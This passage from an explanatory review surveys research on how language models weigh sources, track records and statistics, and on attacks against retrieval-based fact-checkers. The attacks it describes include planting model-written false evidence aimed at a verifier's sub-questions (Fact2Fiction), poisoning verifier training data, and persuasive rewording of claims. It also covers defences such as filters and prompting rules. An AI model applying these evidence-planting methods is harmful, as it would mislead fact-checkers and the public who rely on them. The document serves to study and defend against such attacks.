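OLMo's ability to tell sound methods from unsuitable ones grew during training. The gap between their index scores rose from 0.44 after the model learned from example responses to 0.61 after it trained on problems with checkable answers. The gap between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. This may be because, as Pradhan and Goley suggest, published statistics are almost always consistent, so a model gets little practice at detecting inconsistent ones.

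### A wrong answer that the model can check

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, avoid the dispute over which statistics are impossible by using problems with definite answers. For example, a calculator tool might report 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, when the correct answer is 127. The researchers asked twelve models to judge such proposed answers and, in separate trials, to solve the problems with the same answers given as evidence.

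On logic puzzles whose answers must satisfy a set of conditions, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. In one case, a model rejected every wrong answer and then adopted them all. This is much stronger evidence of a gap between recognizing a flaw and acting on it than the statistics experiment, because the flaw is certain and the model identified it in the same response.

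Kawada and Kellis could read from Llama's activations whether the model had found an answer valid, but changing that part of the activations had almost no effect on its decision. The same kind of change did affect Gemma's decision.

### Swapping the track records

A source's record is a better reason to trust or doubt it than a reported statistic. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree. In one, two sources disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In eight earlier verified cases, one source was right seven times and the other four.

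The researchers measured recognition and influence in separate requests. To test recognition, they asked which source had the better record. To test influence, they asked which location the evidence supported better, then swapped the two records and asked again. If the reliable source says "upper" before the swap and "lower" after it, the effect of the swap is

effect = P(model answers "lower" after the swap) − P(model answers "lower" before it).

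A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, along with two other effects. For text order, a negative number means the model favored the reports more when they came after an earlier trusted record than when they came before it.

| Model | Names the better source (%) | Swapping the records (points) | Independent evidence (points) | Text order (points) |
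|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All seven models could name the better source nearly every time. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice when the records swapped places, while GPT-6 Sol always did. The result for Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0.7 points across only the scenarios where it had identified the better source both times, so occasionally failing to recognize the better source doesn't explain the small effects.

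Taken at face value, the track records are a good reason to change sides. A source that is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds of its answer by 7, and a source that is right half the time adds nothing, so the better source's answer is favored 7 to 1. Eight cases are a small sample, but even a cautious estimate favors the better source. Zhang and colleagues don't mark any choice as correct, which is reasonable because each scenario also has a trusted record of where things were at 10 o'clock. A model that assumes binders rarely move could sensibly stay with the earlier location whoever disputes it. A score of zero shows that a model did not use the track records, but it doesn't show what the model used instead.

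Naming the better of two unequal records is also an easy test. When both sources had equal records, Qwen3.8-27B recognized this at most 3% of the time, while Grok 4.3 always did and GPT-6 Sol did 99% of the time. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol also relied heavily on records, so some of the difference in how much models used the records may come from how well they understood them rather than how willing they were to act on them. This explanation fits GPT-5.4 less well, because it gave the exact number of correct reports for a source 95% of the time, but the swap moved its choices by only 6.3 points.

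### When should independence matter?

GPT-6 Sol seems to fail strangely in the column for independent evidence, which compares two messages that trace back to separate observations with two that pass on the same observation. Independent reports are usually better evidence, but the difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4.

The design explains most of this. In this part of the benchmark, both sources have strong records (seven of eight) or both have weak ones (four of eight). GPT-6 Sol almost always accepted reports from strong sources and almost never accepted reports from weak ones, so changing the records from weak to strong moved its choices by 94.3 points. With a shift that large, the average effect of independence could be at most 5.7 points, however the model treated it.

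A small effect of independence may even be correct. One observation by a strong source favors its answer 7 to 1, and two independent ones favor it 49 to 1, so the choice is the same either way unless the earlier trusted record counts heavily against them. When there are two possible answers, weak sources who are right half the time provide no information, even if they are independent, so sensitivity to independence can be a mistake. From the figures Zhang and colleagues report, the effect for Claude Opus 4.7 was about 74 points with weak sources, where independence matters least, and 36 with strong ones.

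In another arrangement, GPT-6 Sol did respond to independence. Its choices shifted by 42.3 points when two people each reported their own observation instead of passing on the same one. The shift was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 58.7 for Qwen3.5-27B, which had seemed to respond little to independence in the main design. How much a cue affects a model therefore depends on what else is in the prompt.

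This arrangement also tested repetition. When one person repeated the same report, nine of the 11 models with published figures changed their choices by 7 points or less. Claude moved 17.3 points towards the repeated report and GPT-6 Sol moved 23.0 points away from it. Jakob Schuster's group, by contrast, had found a strong repetition bias in all 13 of their models. Most models here may have given the copy little extra weight because the prompt states which original observation each message comes from, which web pages seldom do.

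Text order should not matter in these scenarios, because each report gives the time of the event it describes. It barely affected GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 or Claude, but it moved Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points towards whichever report came last. Swapping the track records changed Qwen's choices by less than a point, so a report's position in the prompt affected them far more than its source did.

### Which models does a finding describe?

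Swapping the track records has an average effect of about 27 points across the 12 models with usable answers, but only Claude Opus 4.7 is close to that average. Each of the eight smaller open models either scored below 9 points or could not answer reliably enough to be scored, while three of the other five models scored above 70. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, ignores a source's track record, but GPT-6 Sol does not.

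Some of the split between the smaller and commercial models could come from reasoning as well as size, because Zhang and colleagues ran the smaller models with extended reasoning switched off and the commercial ones with their providers' own settings. Running the Qwen models with and without extended reasoning would help settle this. Their behavior can also change, since explicit restatements and rules in the prompt made two of them rely more on track records.

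Other experiments show a similar spread when the prompt states how accurate a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and presented a wrong option to it as a source's answer. The table shows how often the model switched to that option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
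|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A source's stated accuracy had little effect on GPT-5.4 or Qwen. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answer whichever source disagreed, while Qwen gave up a correct answer about a quarter of the time, even when the source was usually wrong. Gemma and Claude did adjust to the source, but we can't tell whether they adjusted by the right amount without knowing how sure they were of their first answers.

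Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, supply that missing comparison for two very small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They had each model answer the same four-option questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint, to estimate how likely it was to choose each option. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the option it names by

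shift = log( 3r / (1 − r) ).

A source with a stated accuracy of r = 25% is guessing, so its hint should produce no shift. At lower accuracies, the hint should make the hinted option less likely. Both models still moved towards that option when the prompt said that the source was right 25% of the time, or even 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

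Both models also moved slightly towards the suggestions of "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift was 0.44, enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to about 34%. The models probably did not simply fail to understand negative information, because both moved away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer. Guo and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently, and the evidence on GPT-6 Sol suggests that it probably would.

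The difference between successive models from one company may matter most for interpreting the rest of this research. GPT-5.4, which appears in many of the 2026 experiments, largely ignored track records in this benchmark and responded strongly to independent evidence. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse in the same scenarios. Results for one version may therefore not hold for the next, even when both always correctly identify the source with the better track record.

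## Can attackers use these cues to mislead fact-checking systems?

Attackers can mislead fact-checking systems by planting false evidence, and in laboratory tests a handful of short texts is often enough. How much the cues contribute is less clear, because nearly every published attack changes both the content of the evidence and its presentation. A few comparisons that come close to separating the two suggest that repeating the claim mainly helps a false document get retrieved, and that the document's content matters more once a model reads it.

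### Many attacks, few defenses

Liu and colleagues' survey sorts the published attacks by what the attacker changes. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, put the survey's total at 53 and note that fewer than a quarter of these attacks have a matching defense. Of the 53 attacks, 38 target claims, 13 target evidence, and the other two produce misleading claims and evidence together.

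Of the attacks on claims, 22 change characters or words, like the edits that caused problems for earlier verifiers, and 16 write new sentences. Some of these attacks make retrieval worse. When researchers rewrote FEVER claims in a chatty style, one search tool's recall (the share of relevant documents it found) fell from 90% to 72.2%.

In one attack, researchers added articles written by a disinformation generator to the evidence collection. The verifier became less accurate as they added more articles. Its verdicts were especially easy to change on claims labeled "not enough information", probably because the collection held no genuine evidence to contradict the planted articles.

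Many of these tests used BERT or similar fine-tuned verifiers. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 and found that research on such attacks against language models is still limited but growing.

### Planting evidence for a fact-checking agent

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li et al., 2025) attacks two systems, DEFAME and InFact, in which a language model plans its own searches. Both systems split a claim into smaller questions, look for evidence on each and combine the answers. This gives some protection, because a planted text that only repeats the claim may not answer any of the smaller questions. The attack plants false evidence that answers those questions. It also uses the explanation that a fact-checker publishes with its verdict, which reveals the evidence the verdict was based on.

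The claims came from AVeriTeC, where each claim has its own collection of about 820 pieces of evidence from the web. He and colleagues used only claims that a system had judged correctly before the attack, and counted how often the attack reversed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa. The attack and the systems both used GPT-4o mini. The table shows the results for DEFAME when the planted texts, each at most 30 words long, equaled 1% of the collection (about eight texts) or 8% (about 66).

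| Planted text | Share of retrieved evidence, 1% planted | Verdicts reversed, 1% planted | Share of retrieved evidence, 8% planted | Verdicts reversed, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim itself, or a bare denial of a true one | 49.9% | 17.8% | 52.5% | 18.2% |
| False evidence written by a model | 48.1% | 24.5% | 78.8% | 42.4% |
| False evidence with the claim attached | 65.6% | 33.5% | 83.9% | 42.4% |
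| Fact2Fiction | 64.8% | 42.4% | 95.1% | 63.6% |

Some verdicts would probably change on a second run even without an attack, so differences between rows are more informative than any single rate.

Comparing the second and third rows comes close to testing a cue by itself. Attaching the claim adds no evidence, much like the prefix that named the question in ConflictingQA. With 1% planted, attaching the claim raised both the share of retrieved evidence that was false and the number of reversed verdicts. With 8% planted, false evidence already filled most of the results, and attaching the claim didn't reverse any additional verdicts. The advantage also nearly disappeared in InFact (43.4% without the claim, 45.3% with it) and in a simpler system that searches for the whole claim at once (56.6% and 57.4%). If the attached claim made a text more convincing to the verifier, the advantage should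 have remained in these cases. Attaching the claim seems to have worked mainly by getting the text retrieved, although the model may not have written identical evidence for the two attacks.

Content made more of a difference. With 1% planted, the third and fourth attacks supplied almost the same share of DEFAME's evidence, but the share of verdicts reversed was nine percentage points higher with Fact2Fiction. He and colleagues conclude that Fact2Fiction's false evidence was better. That evidence also answered the system's smaller questions more directly, so this comparison, like several earlier ones, cannot fully separate the effect of better content from that of a clearer answer.

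The published explanations helped the attacker choose which points to target. When He and colleagues spread the planted texts evenly over the smaller questions instead of favoring the points that the explanation relied on, the attack's success rate with 1% planted fell from 42.4% to 34.6% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% for InFact. Withholding the explanations as a defense would make it harder for readers to judge whether a verdict is sound.

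### Fabricated evidence that nothing contradicts

In *The Facade of Truth*, Herun Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when all the evidence in the prompt supports a false claim. (A different Wan led the ConflictingQA study.) The researchers had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims, from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions, and write supporting evidence. GPT-4.1 then criticized and rewrote the evidence over several rounds. The full set has 4,800 cases.

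Seven models rated how much they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Qwen-turbo with and without extended reasoning counts as two models. The table shows the average ratings for the subtle distortions.

| Model | Claim alone | With draft evidence | After one rewrite | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
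| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The paper's main result is that belief in false claims rose by an average of 93%, but this percentage depends on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 1. Qwen2.5-32B's ratings rose from 1.90 to 3.69, an increase of 94%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would give an increase of 199%. The change in points is a clearer measure. The seven models' ratings of the subtle distortions rose by an average of about 1.6 points on the scale from 1 to 5, which took most of the models from disbelief to moderate belief.

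The drafts changed these ratings by less than a quarter of a point in either direction, so models don't believe a claim just because something in the prompt supports it. The first rewrite made most of the difference, but it both removed conflicts with well-known facts and made the evidence read more like credible journalism. Herun Wan and colleagues did not test drafts rewritten in a journalistic style with their factual conflicts left in, so their results don't show whether style had any effect of its own.

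Whether the models made a mistake is also debatable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and the models did not have the original news article to compare it with. A careful reader in the same position might well have believed a subtle distortion. The models were more skeptical of overt falsehoods, which they had better reason to doubt. GPT-5's average rating for these reached only 2.86 after three rewrites.

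Extended reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous. Its ratings for the claims alone were about the same with and without reasoning, but after three rewrites they were 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reason puts too much weight on whether the evidence is coherent. If so, more reasoning may not help expose a well-constructed falsehood, though this comparison covers only one model.

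The effect also appeared with misinformation from 16 existing datasets, where GPT-5's average belief rose from 1.65 to 3.14 after five rewrites. In another test, with 800 requests for advice, the fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often from a cautious option to a riskier one.

### One accurate document beside a false one

The health study from the University of Waterloo, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, comes closest to separating the effects of content and wording, because it includes several kinds of false document. Its 49 questions ask whether a treatment works, and the correct answers are based on medical evidence. Six models answered each question, first with no document and then with one. The table shows how often three of them correctly answered neutrally worded questions about general health.

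| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| Accurate web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Accurate page with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| Real page with harmful misinformation | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.0% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| False page written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

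Inverting the facts on an accurate page lowered all three models' accuracy by more than 60 points. The inverted pages presumably kept much of their original form, so most of that drop must come from the false content.

The paraphrased pages, which were supposed to keep the harmful position in different words, misled the models 14 to 25 points less than the original harmful pages did. A second rewriting method gave similar results, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Model-written prose was therefore not more persuasive in itself. However, the comparison is imperfect because there were 229 paraphrases and 175 originals, and a paraphrase may have softened the original's position without reversing it.

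The pages written from scratch were by far the most damaging. The researchers think these pages were more persuasive because they were more fluent and confident. But the paraphrases were fluent too, and they did much less harm. The model that wrote the pages from scratch had been given the question and the wrong answer, so its pages probably also answered the question more directly than real web pages do.

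Adding an accurate document made GPT-4.1 much more accurate, but the misleading page still did a lot of damage. In one condition, the user's phrasing pointed towards the correct answer. The model was right 1.7% of the time when the prompt contained only a page written from scratch to mislead. When the prompt also contained an accurate page, the model was right 39.1% of the time if that page came first and 45.0% if it came second. Both figures are less than half of the 92.5% it achieved with no documents.

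GPT-4.1's accuracy also depended on how many of the passages were misleading. It was right only 4.35% of the time when the prompt held eight passages from the misleading pages and two accurate ones, but nearly always right when eight of the ten passages were accurate. Repetition bias may explain some of this, although the misleading passages were not simply copies of one another.

In a further test, a ranking program chose the ten passages. Between 92% and 94% of them came from the model-written false pages, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 13.0% for general health and 24.9% for COVID-19. The researchers treat this as evidence that such pages rank very highly. However, they had made six false versions of every accurate page, so about 78% of the documents were false before any ranking. The program did favor false pages, but by much less than the 92% and 94% suggest.

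A Waterloo thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, extends this work to claim verification. The five models it tested often reversed their verdicts when the evidence was changed to support the opposite side, both on scientific claims about COVID-19 and on rumors covered by journalists. The thesis treats this as a weakness, but in the symmetric FEVER test, reversing the verdict was the correct response, and BERT often failed to do it. Whether a verifier should reverse its verdict depends on whether the new evidence is true, so it has to judge that as well as which side the evidence supports.

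### Rewording the claim

An attacker can also reword the claim instead of changing the evidence. Leite and colleagues had a small language model rewrite claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS using persuasion techniques common in disinformation. For example, one false claim was rewritten as the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The researchers checked samples by hand and kept the 15 techniques that usually preserved the claim's label.

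The main tests used fine-tuned verifiers, so the results are weaker evidence about prompted ones. When the verifiers were given the annotators' evidence, a randomly chosen technique lowered accuracy on FEVER by up to 17.9 points, compared with at most 10 for the lexical edits and ordinary paraphrases. An attacker who could try all 15 versions and choose the most damaging one reduced accuracy to between 12.7% and 16.4%.

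The last figures are so low partly because the attacker gets 15 attempts at each claim. If a verifier judges any one version correctly 72% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 15 correctly is 0.72^15, or less than 1%. Real errors are not independent, since some claims are easy to judge in any wording, but nearly any imperfect verifier would score poorly on this test.

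The persuasion itself may not have caused most of the errors, because the most damaging techniques removed concrete information and made the claim ambiguous. If a claim says that somebody handed over a baton, for example, the verifier has to work out what happened before it can compare the claim with the evidence. A technique could stay in the test even if nearly a fifth of its rewritten claims had failed to keep their label. Fewer than 1.5% of the claims switched between true and false, so some of the others may have become too vague to check, but the verifier still had to answer "true" or "false". A fairer test of persuasive tone would keep every name, date and event from the original claim and add only the rhetoric.

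### False evidence in the training data

Fine-tuned verifiers are vulnerable to fluent false evidence too, and an attacker can introduce it during training. Qazi and colleagues had a language model write five misleading sentences for every training claim in two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, and mixed these sentences with real evidence from the web. They then trained DeBERTa on the claims and the evidence a retriever found for each, and tested it with clean evidence.

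The attack therefore damaged the verifier during training, and the finished verifier never had to judge a planted document. Many training claims kept their correct label but were paired with evidence that pointed the other way. A network trained on such pairs presumably learns the wrong relation between evidence and verdict, or learns to ignore the evidence.

The false sentences made up only 3.1% of RAWFC's training evidence and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW's, but up to 35.2% of what the retriever selected for training. Qazi and colleagues report that F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by up to 46.9%, but that figure comes from a single training run. Averaged over five runs, F1 on LIAR-RAW fell from 0.271 to 0.140 with one retriever and from 0.266 to 0.133 with another. On RAWFC, the falls were about 0.04, not much larger than the variation between runs.

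LIAR-RAW has six labels for degrees of truth, so random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common. DeBERTa performed poorly on this dataset even with clean training data, and with contamination it did no better than guessing.

Qazi and colleagues also built a filter called GLAD, which looks for passages that don't fit with the others. It examines 20 retrieved passages, scores each one and keeps the ten with the lowest scores:

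suspicion = ½ × distance in meaning + ½ × distance in vocabulary.

The distance in meaning is one minus the passage's average similarity to the other 19. The distance in vocabulary measures how far the passage's words are from those of the largest group of similar passages, with a penalty if the passage belongs to a small group. GLAD rescales both distances from 0 to 1 before adding them.

The filter removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences, though discarding ten of the 20 passages at random would have removed about half. The vocabulary score by itself did worse than chance, catching only 17% to 27%, but it improved the results when combined with the score for meaning. On LIAR-RAW, the filter raised F1 to 0.236 and 0.239, recovering 73% and 80% of the loss. On clean data it changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an operator could leave it running without much harm to performance.

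GLAD depends on most of the retrieved evidence being genuine. In Qazi's tests, false sentences made up about a third of the evidence at most. In the Fact2Fiction attack on DEFAME, they made up 65% to 95%, so a filter that discards the passages least like the rest might discard the genuine ones. A filter tested by He and colleagues does the opposite, removing tightly clustered passages because planted texts tend to resemble one another. It lowered Fact2Fiction's success against DEFAME from 42.4% to 26.0%. A defender would have to know whether most of the evidence is genuine or planted before choosing between the two filters, and neither checks whether a passage is true.

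Qazi and colleagues also acknowledge that one model wrote all their false evidence and that their attacker knew nothing about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could try to write passages that fit in better.

### When verifiers ignore their evidence

The attacks suggest that models follow whatever evidence they are given, but other experiments suggest that they sometimes ignore it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. They asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A verifier that relies on its evidence should change its verdict to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

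To measure how much of a model's original accuracy survives, they calculate

share kept after round r = accuracy after round r ÷ accuracy before any deletion.

A high share means that the model keeps giving the original correct verdict without the sentences it cited.

| Model | FEVER accuracy before deletion | Share kept after one round, FEVER | Share kept after four rounds, FEVER | Share kept after four rounds, SciFact |
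|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 83% | 56% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 89% | 89% | 85% |

The results for prompted models don't fully support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. On SciFact and two other datasets about climate and COVID-19, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Qwen all lost at least 96% of their accuracy by the fourth round. A model can also legitimately keep some accuracy after the first round, because another sentence in the document may support the same verdict. Memory is a more likely explanation on FEVER, whose claims concern facts from Wikipedia, and for Llama, which kept almost a third of its accuracy there.

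The fine-tuned Llama is a much clearer case. It was the most accurate model on FEVER, but its answers hardly changed when its evidence was removed. One reason is that it was trained only on supported and refuted claims, so it had no examples of answering "not enough information". A verifier can therefore score high with the right evidence in the prompt even if it barely needs that evidence, as BERT did in 2019.

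Deng and colleagues corrected this by training Llama on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it, with the second labelled "not enough information". The new version was 95.7% accurate on FEVER, and its accuracy fell to about 1% of that level after the first round. On Climate-FEVER, however, it was 74.9% accurate, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This training might make a verifier easier to attack. A model that sets its own knowledge aside when evidence is missing may also do so when the evidence is false. Deng and colleagues removed evidence but did not add false evidence, so the risk remains untested.

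The two sets of findings are compatible. In the Waterloo study, GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the general health questions correctly with no documents, and 4.4% with a false page written to mislead it. The model could use what it had learned in training when it had no documents, but one such page was usually enough to override that knowledge.

Verifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them and the right evidence is in the prompt. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced 62 errors on claims that had reference evidence, and in 56 of them the system had received all of it. Fact2Fiction excluded claims that a system had already judged wrongly, so its success rates measure only the errors an attack adds.

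### Chat assistants on the open web

Most of these tests put false evidence into a prompt or a prepared collection. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) instead examined products that search the web. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five topics that attract misinformation, and assessed how credible each assistant's cited sources were and whether those sources supported its answer.

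Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. But, as in the GEO experiments, a citation doesn't show that the assistant accepted the page's claims. Vykopal and colleagues did not plant any pages, so their results measure users' exposure to poor sources rather than the assistants' vulnerability to an attack.

A real attacker has to get a page into the search results first. AVeriTeC's evidence came from Google searches covering 397,491 sources, including sites where anybody can post. He and colleagues argue that this makes planted evidence realistic. However, they added their texts to the finished collection, so they did not have to make them rank on Google. Generative engine optimization might help an attacker do that, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Publishing the material may be cheap. Qazi and colleagues cite a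 2024 demonstration that placing malicious content in widely used datasets, including snapshots of Wikipedia, would cost less than $60.

The subject of the claim probably matters as well. With a real harmful page in the prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 70.3% of the neutral questions about COVID-19 treatments but only 37.7% of those about general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Without documents, it did about equally well on both. The Waterloo researchers suggest that developers have put more effort into training models to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The pages themselves may also explain some of the difference, because the harmful COVID-19 pages were news articles and the others came from general websites. The gap was smaller when a model wrote the false pages from scratch, with accuracy of 19.2% on COVID-19 and 4.4% on general health.

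An attacker who wants to spread a false incubation period for Malaysian plover eggs would have several advantages. Few other pages discuss the subject, so a new one faces little competition in the search results, and developers have had no reason to train models against misinformation about plovers. The model can compare the false figure with the true one if the search also finds the ornithologists' report, but if it finds only the hotel's blog, nothing in the prompt will contradict the figure of 50 days.

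## Which defences make models weigh reliability instead?

A useful defence lowers a model's trust in bad evidence but not in good evidence. A model that distrusted everything it read would not believe the hotel's blog, but it would also reject the ornithologists' figure of 30 days. A fair test therefore has to include both good and bad evidence, but many published tests include only one.

Detailed prompts make some larger models more discerning, and publisher ratings help a little. The biggest gains seem to come from giving the model evidence that people have already checked, so it has much less to weigh. Shuffling the passages or filtering out the ones that don't fit, as GLAD does, can also help, but neither gives a model information about which source is more reliable.

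### Asking for a check of the statistics

In the workplace chats of Pradhan and Goley, an analyst's figure disagreed with three other sources, and impossible statistics often made the analyst more convincing. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding one of three instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model:

- The generic instruction asked the model to think carefully and evaluate all the sources critically.
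- The statistical instruction asked it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and to flag any source whose numbers didn't add up.
- The checklist asked whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits of measurement, and whether the method suited the study. It told the model to give less weight to a source that failed any of these checks.

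The checklist covers every kind of flaw in the experiment but doesn't give the faulty numbers. Pradhan and Goley intended it as a best case, because a real operator would not know in advance which flaws to list.

The generic instruction had little effect. The table shows how far five of the models followed the analyst under the other two instructions, from 0 (staying with the other sources) to 1 (adopting the analyst's figure).

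| Model | Analyst's statistics | No instruction | Statistical instruction | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Valid | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Impossible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Valid | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Impossible | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Valid | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Impossible | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
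| Qwen3-32B | Valid | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | Impossible | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Valid | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Impossible | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley's figures suggest that prompting can make models more selective, although they conclude that it produces only blanket skepticism, because models that gave impossible statistics less weight also gave valid ones less. With the statistical instruction, Opus gave impossible statistics 0.24 less weight and valid ones only 0.05 less, which is close to what a defense should do. The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all five models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in the case of Opus.

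However, the checklist also lowered Sonnet's trust in valid statistics, from 0.72 to 0.42. In Haiku, Qwen and OLMo, the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew mainly because valid ones became more persuasive, while impossible ones stayed about as persuasive or became more so. The analyst is the only source in the chat who reports statistical details, so the checklist's focus on statistics may have drawn these models' attention to the analyst.

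Models may also have been right to lose some trust in "valid" statistics. In the public-health case, the valid message reports a correlation of 0.71. Pradhan and Goley estimate that measurement error caps such correlations at between 0.62 and 0.75, so a model applying the second check could reasonably object to 0.71 as well. Three other sources also disagree with the analyst, so moving two thirds of the way to the analyst's figure may not have been right in the first place.

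### Spelling out records and origins

Many models could say which source had the better track record without using it to choose an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether extra text could change this in three Qwen models. They ran all 500 of their fictional scenarios as before, and then again with one of four additions just before the final question:

- irrelevant text of about the same length as the structured record
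- the relevant facts restated in prose, including each source's record and the origin of each report
- the same facts as a structured record, arranged by source
- the structured record plus a rule for weighing evidence.

Under the rule, the model had to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It was not supposed to count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent, or to base its answer on the order of the text alone.

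The table shows how far the models' choices moved, in percentage points, when the two sources' track records changed places.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both 27-billion-parameter models rely more on the records, and arranging the facts neatly added little or nothing. The rule raised the effect by a further 39.2 and 47.2 points. The larger models evidently had the information they needed but did not use it much until the prompt told them to.

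The same rule did not change how the nine-billion-parameter model used track records, although the model could name the better source about 86% of the time. The model did respond to another part of the rule, as the effect of replacing a shared observation with separate ones rose from 36.2 points with the structured record to 58.2 with the rule. Operators therefore can't assume that a model that follows one part of an instruction will follow the rest.

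The added text also reduced the influence of presentation order in the larger models. Adding the record and rule cut the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 1.7. But irrelevant text alone cut it to 16.0, so much of the improvement did not depend on better information about the sources. In the smallest model, every addition increased the order effect.

When a trusted record settled the question, all three models remained 100% accurate with every addition, which is reassuring, but this is the easiest case. Qwen3.5-27B responded less well to repetition. Without any added text, its choices moved 1.2 points towards a report that the same person repeated. With the record and rule, they moved 17.2 points away from it, although repeating a report should make it neither more nor less believable.

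The bigger, practical obstacle is that a web search returns pages without a verified history of each publisher's past claims or a note of where each claim came from. Zhang and colleagues could write an accurate record because they had invented the sources, but for real pages somebody would have to compile this information first. Newer models may need less prompting once they have it, since GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time without added text.

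### Telling the model about the publisher

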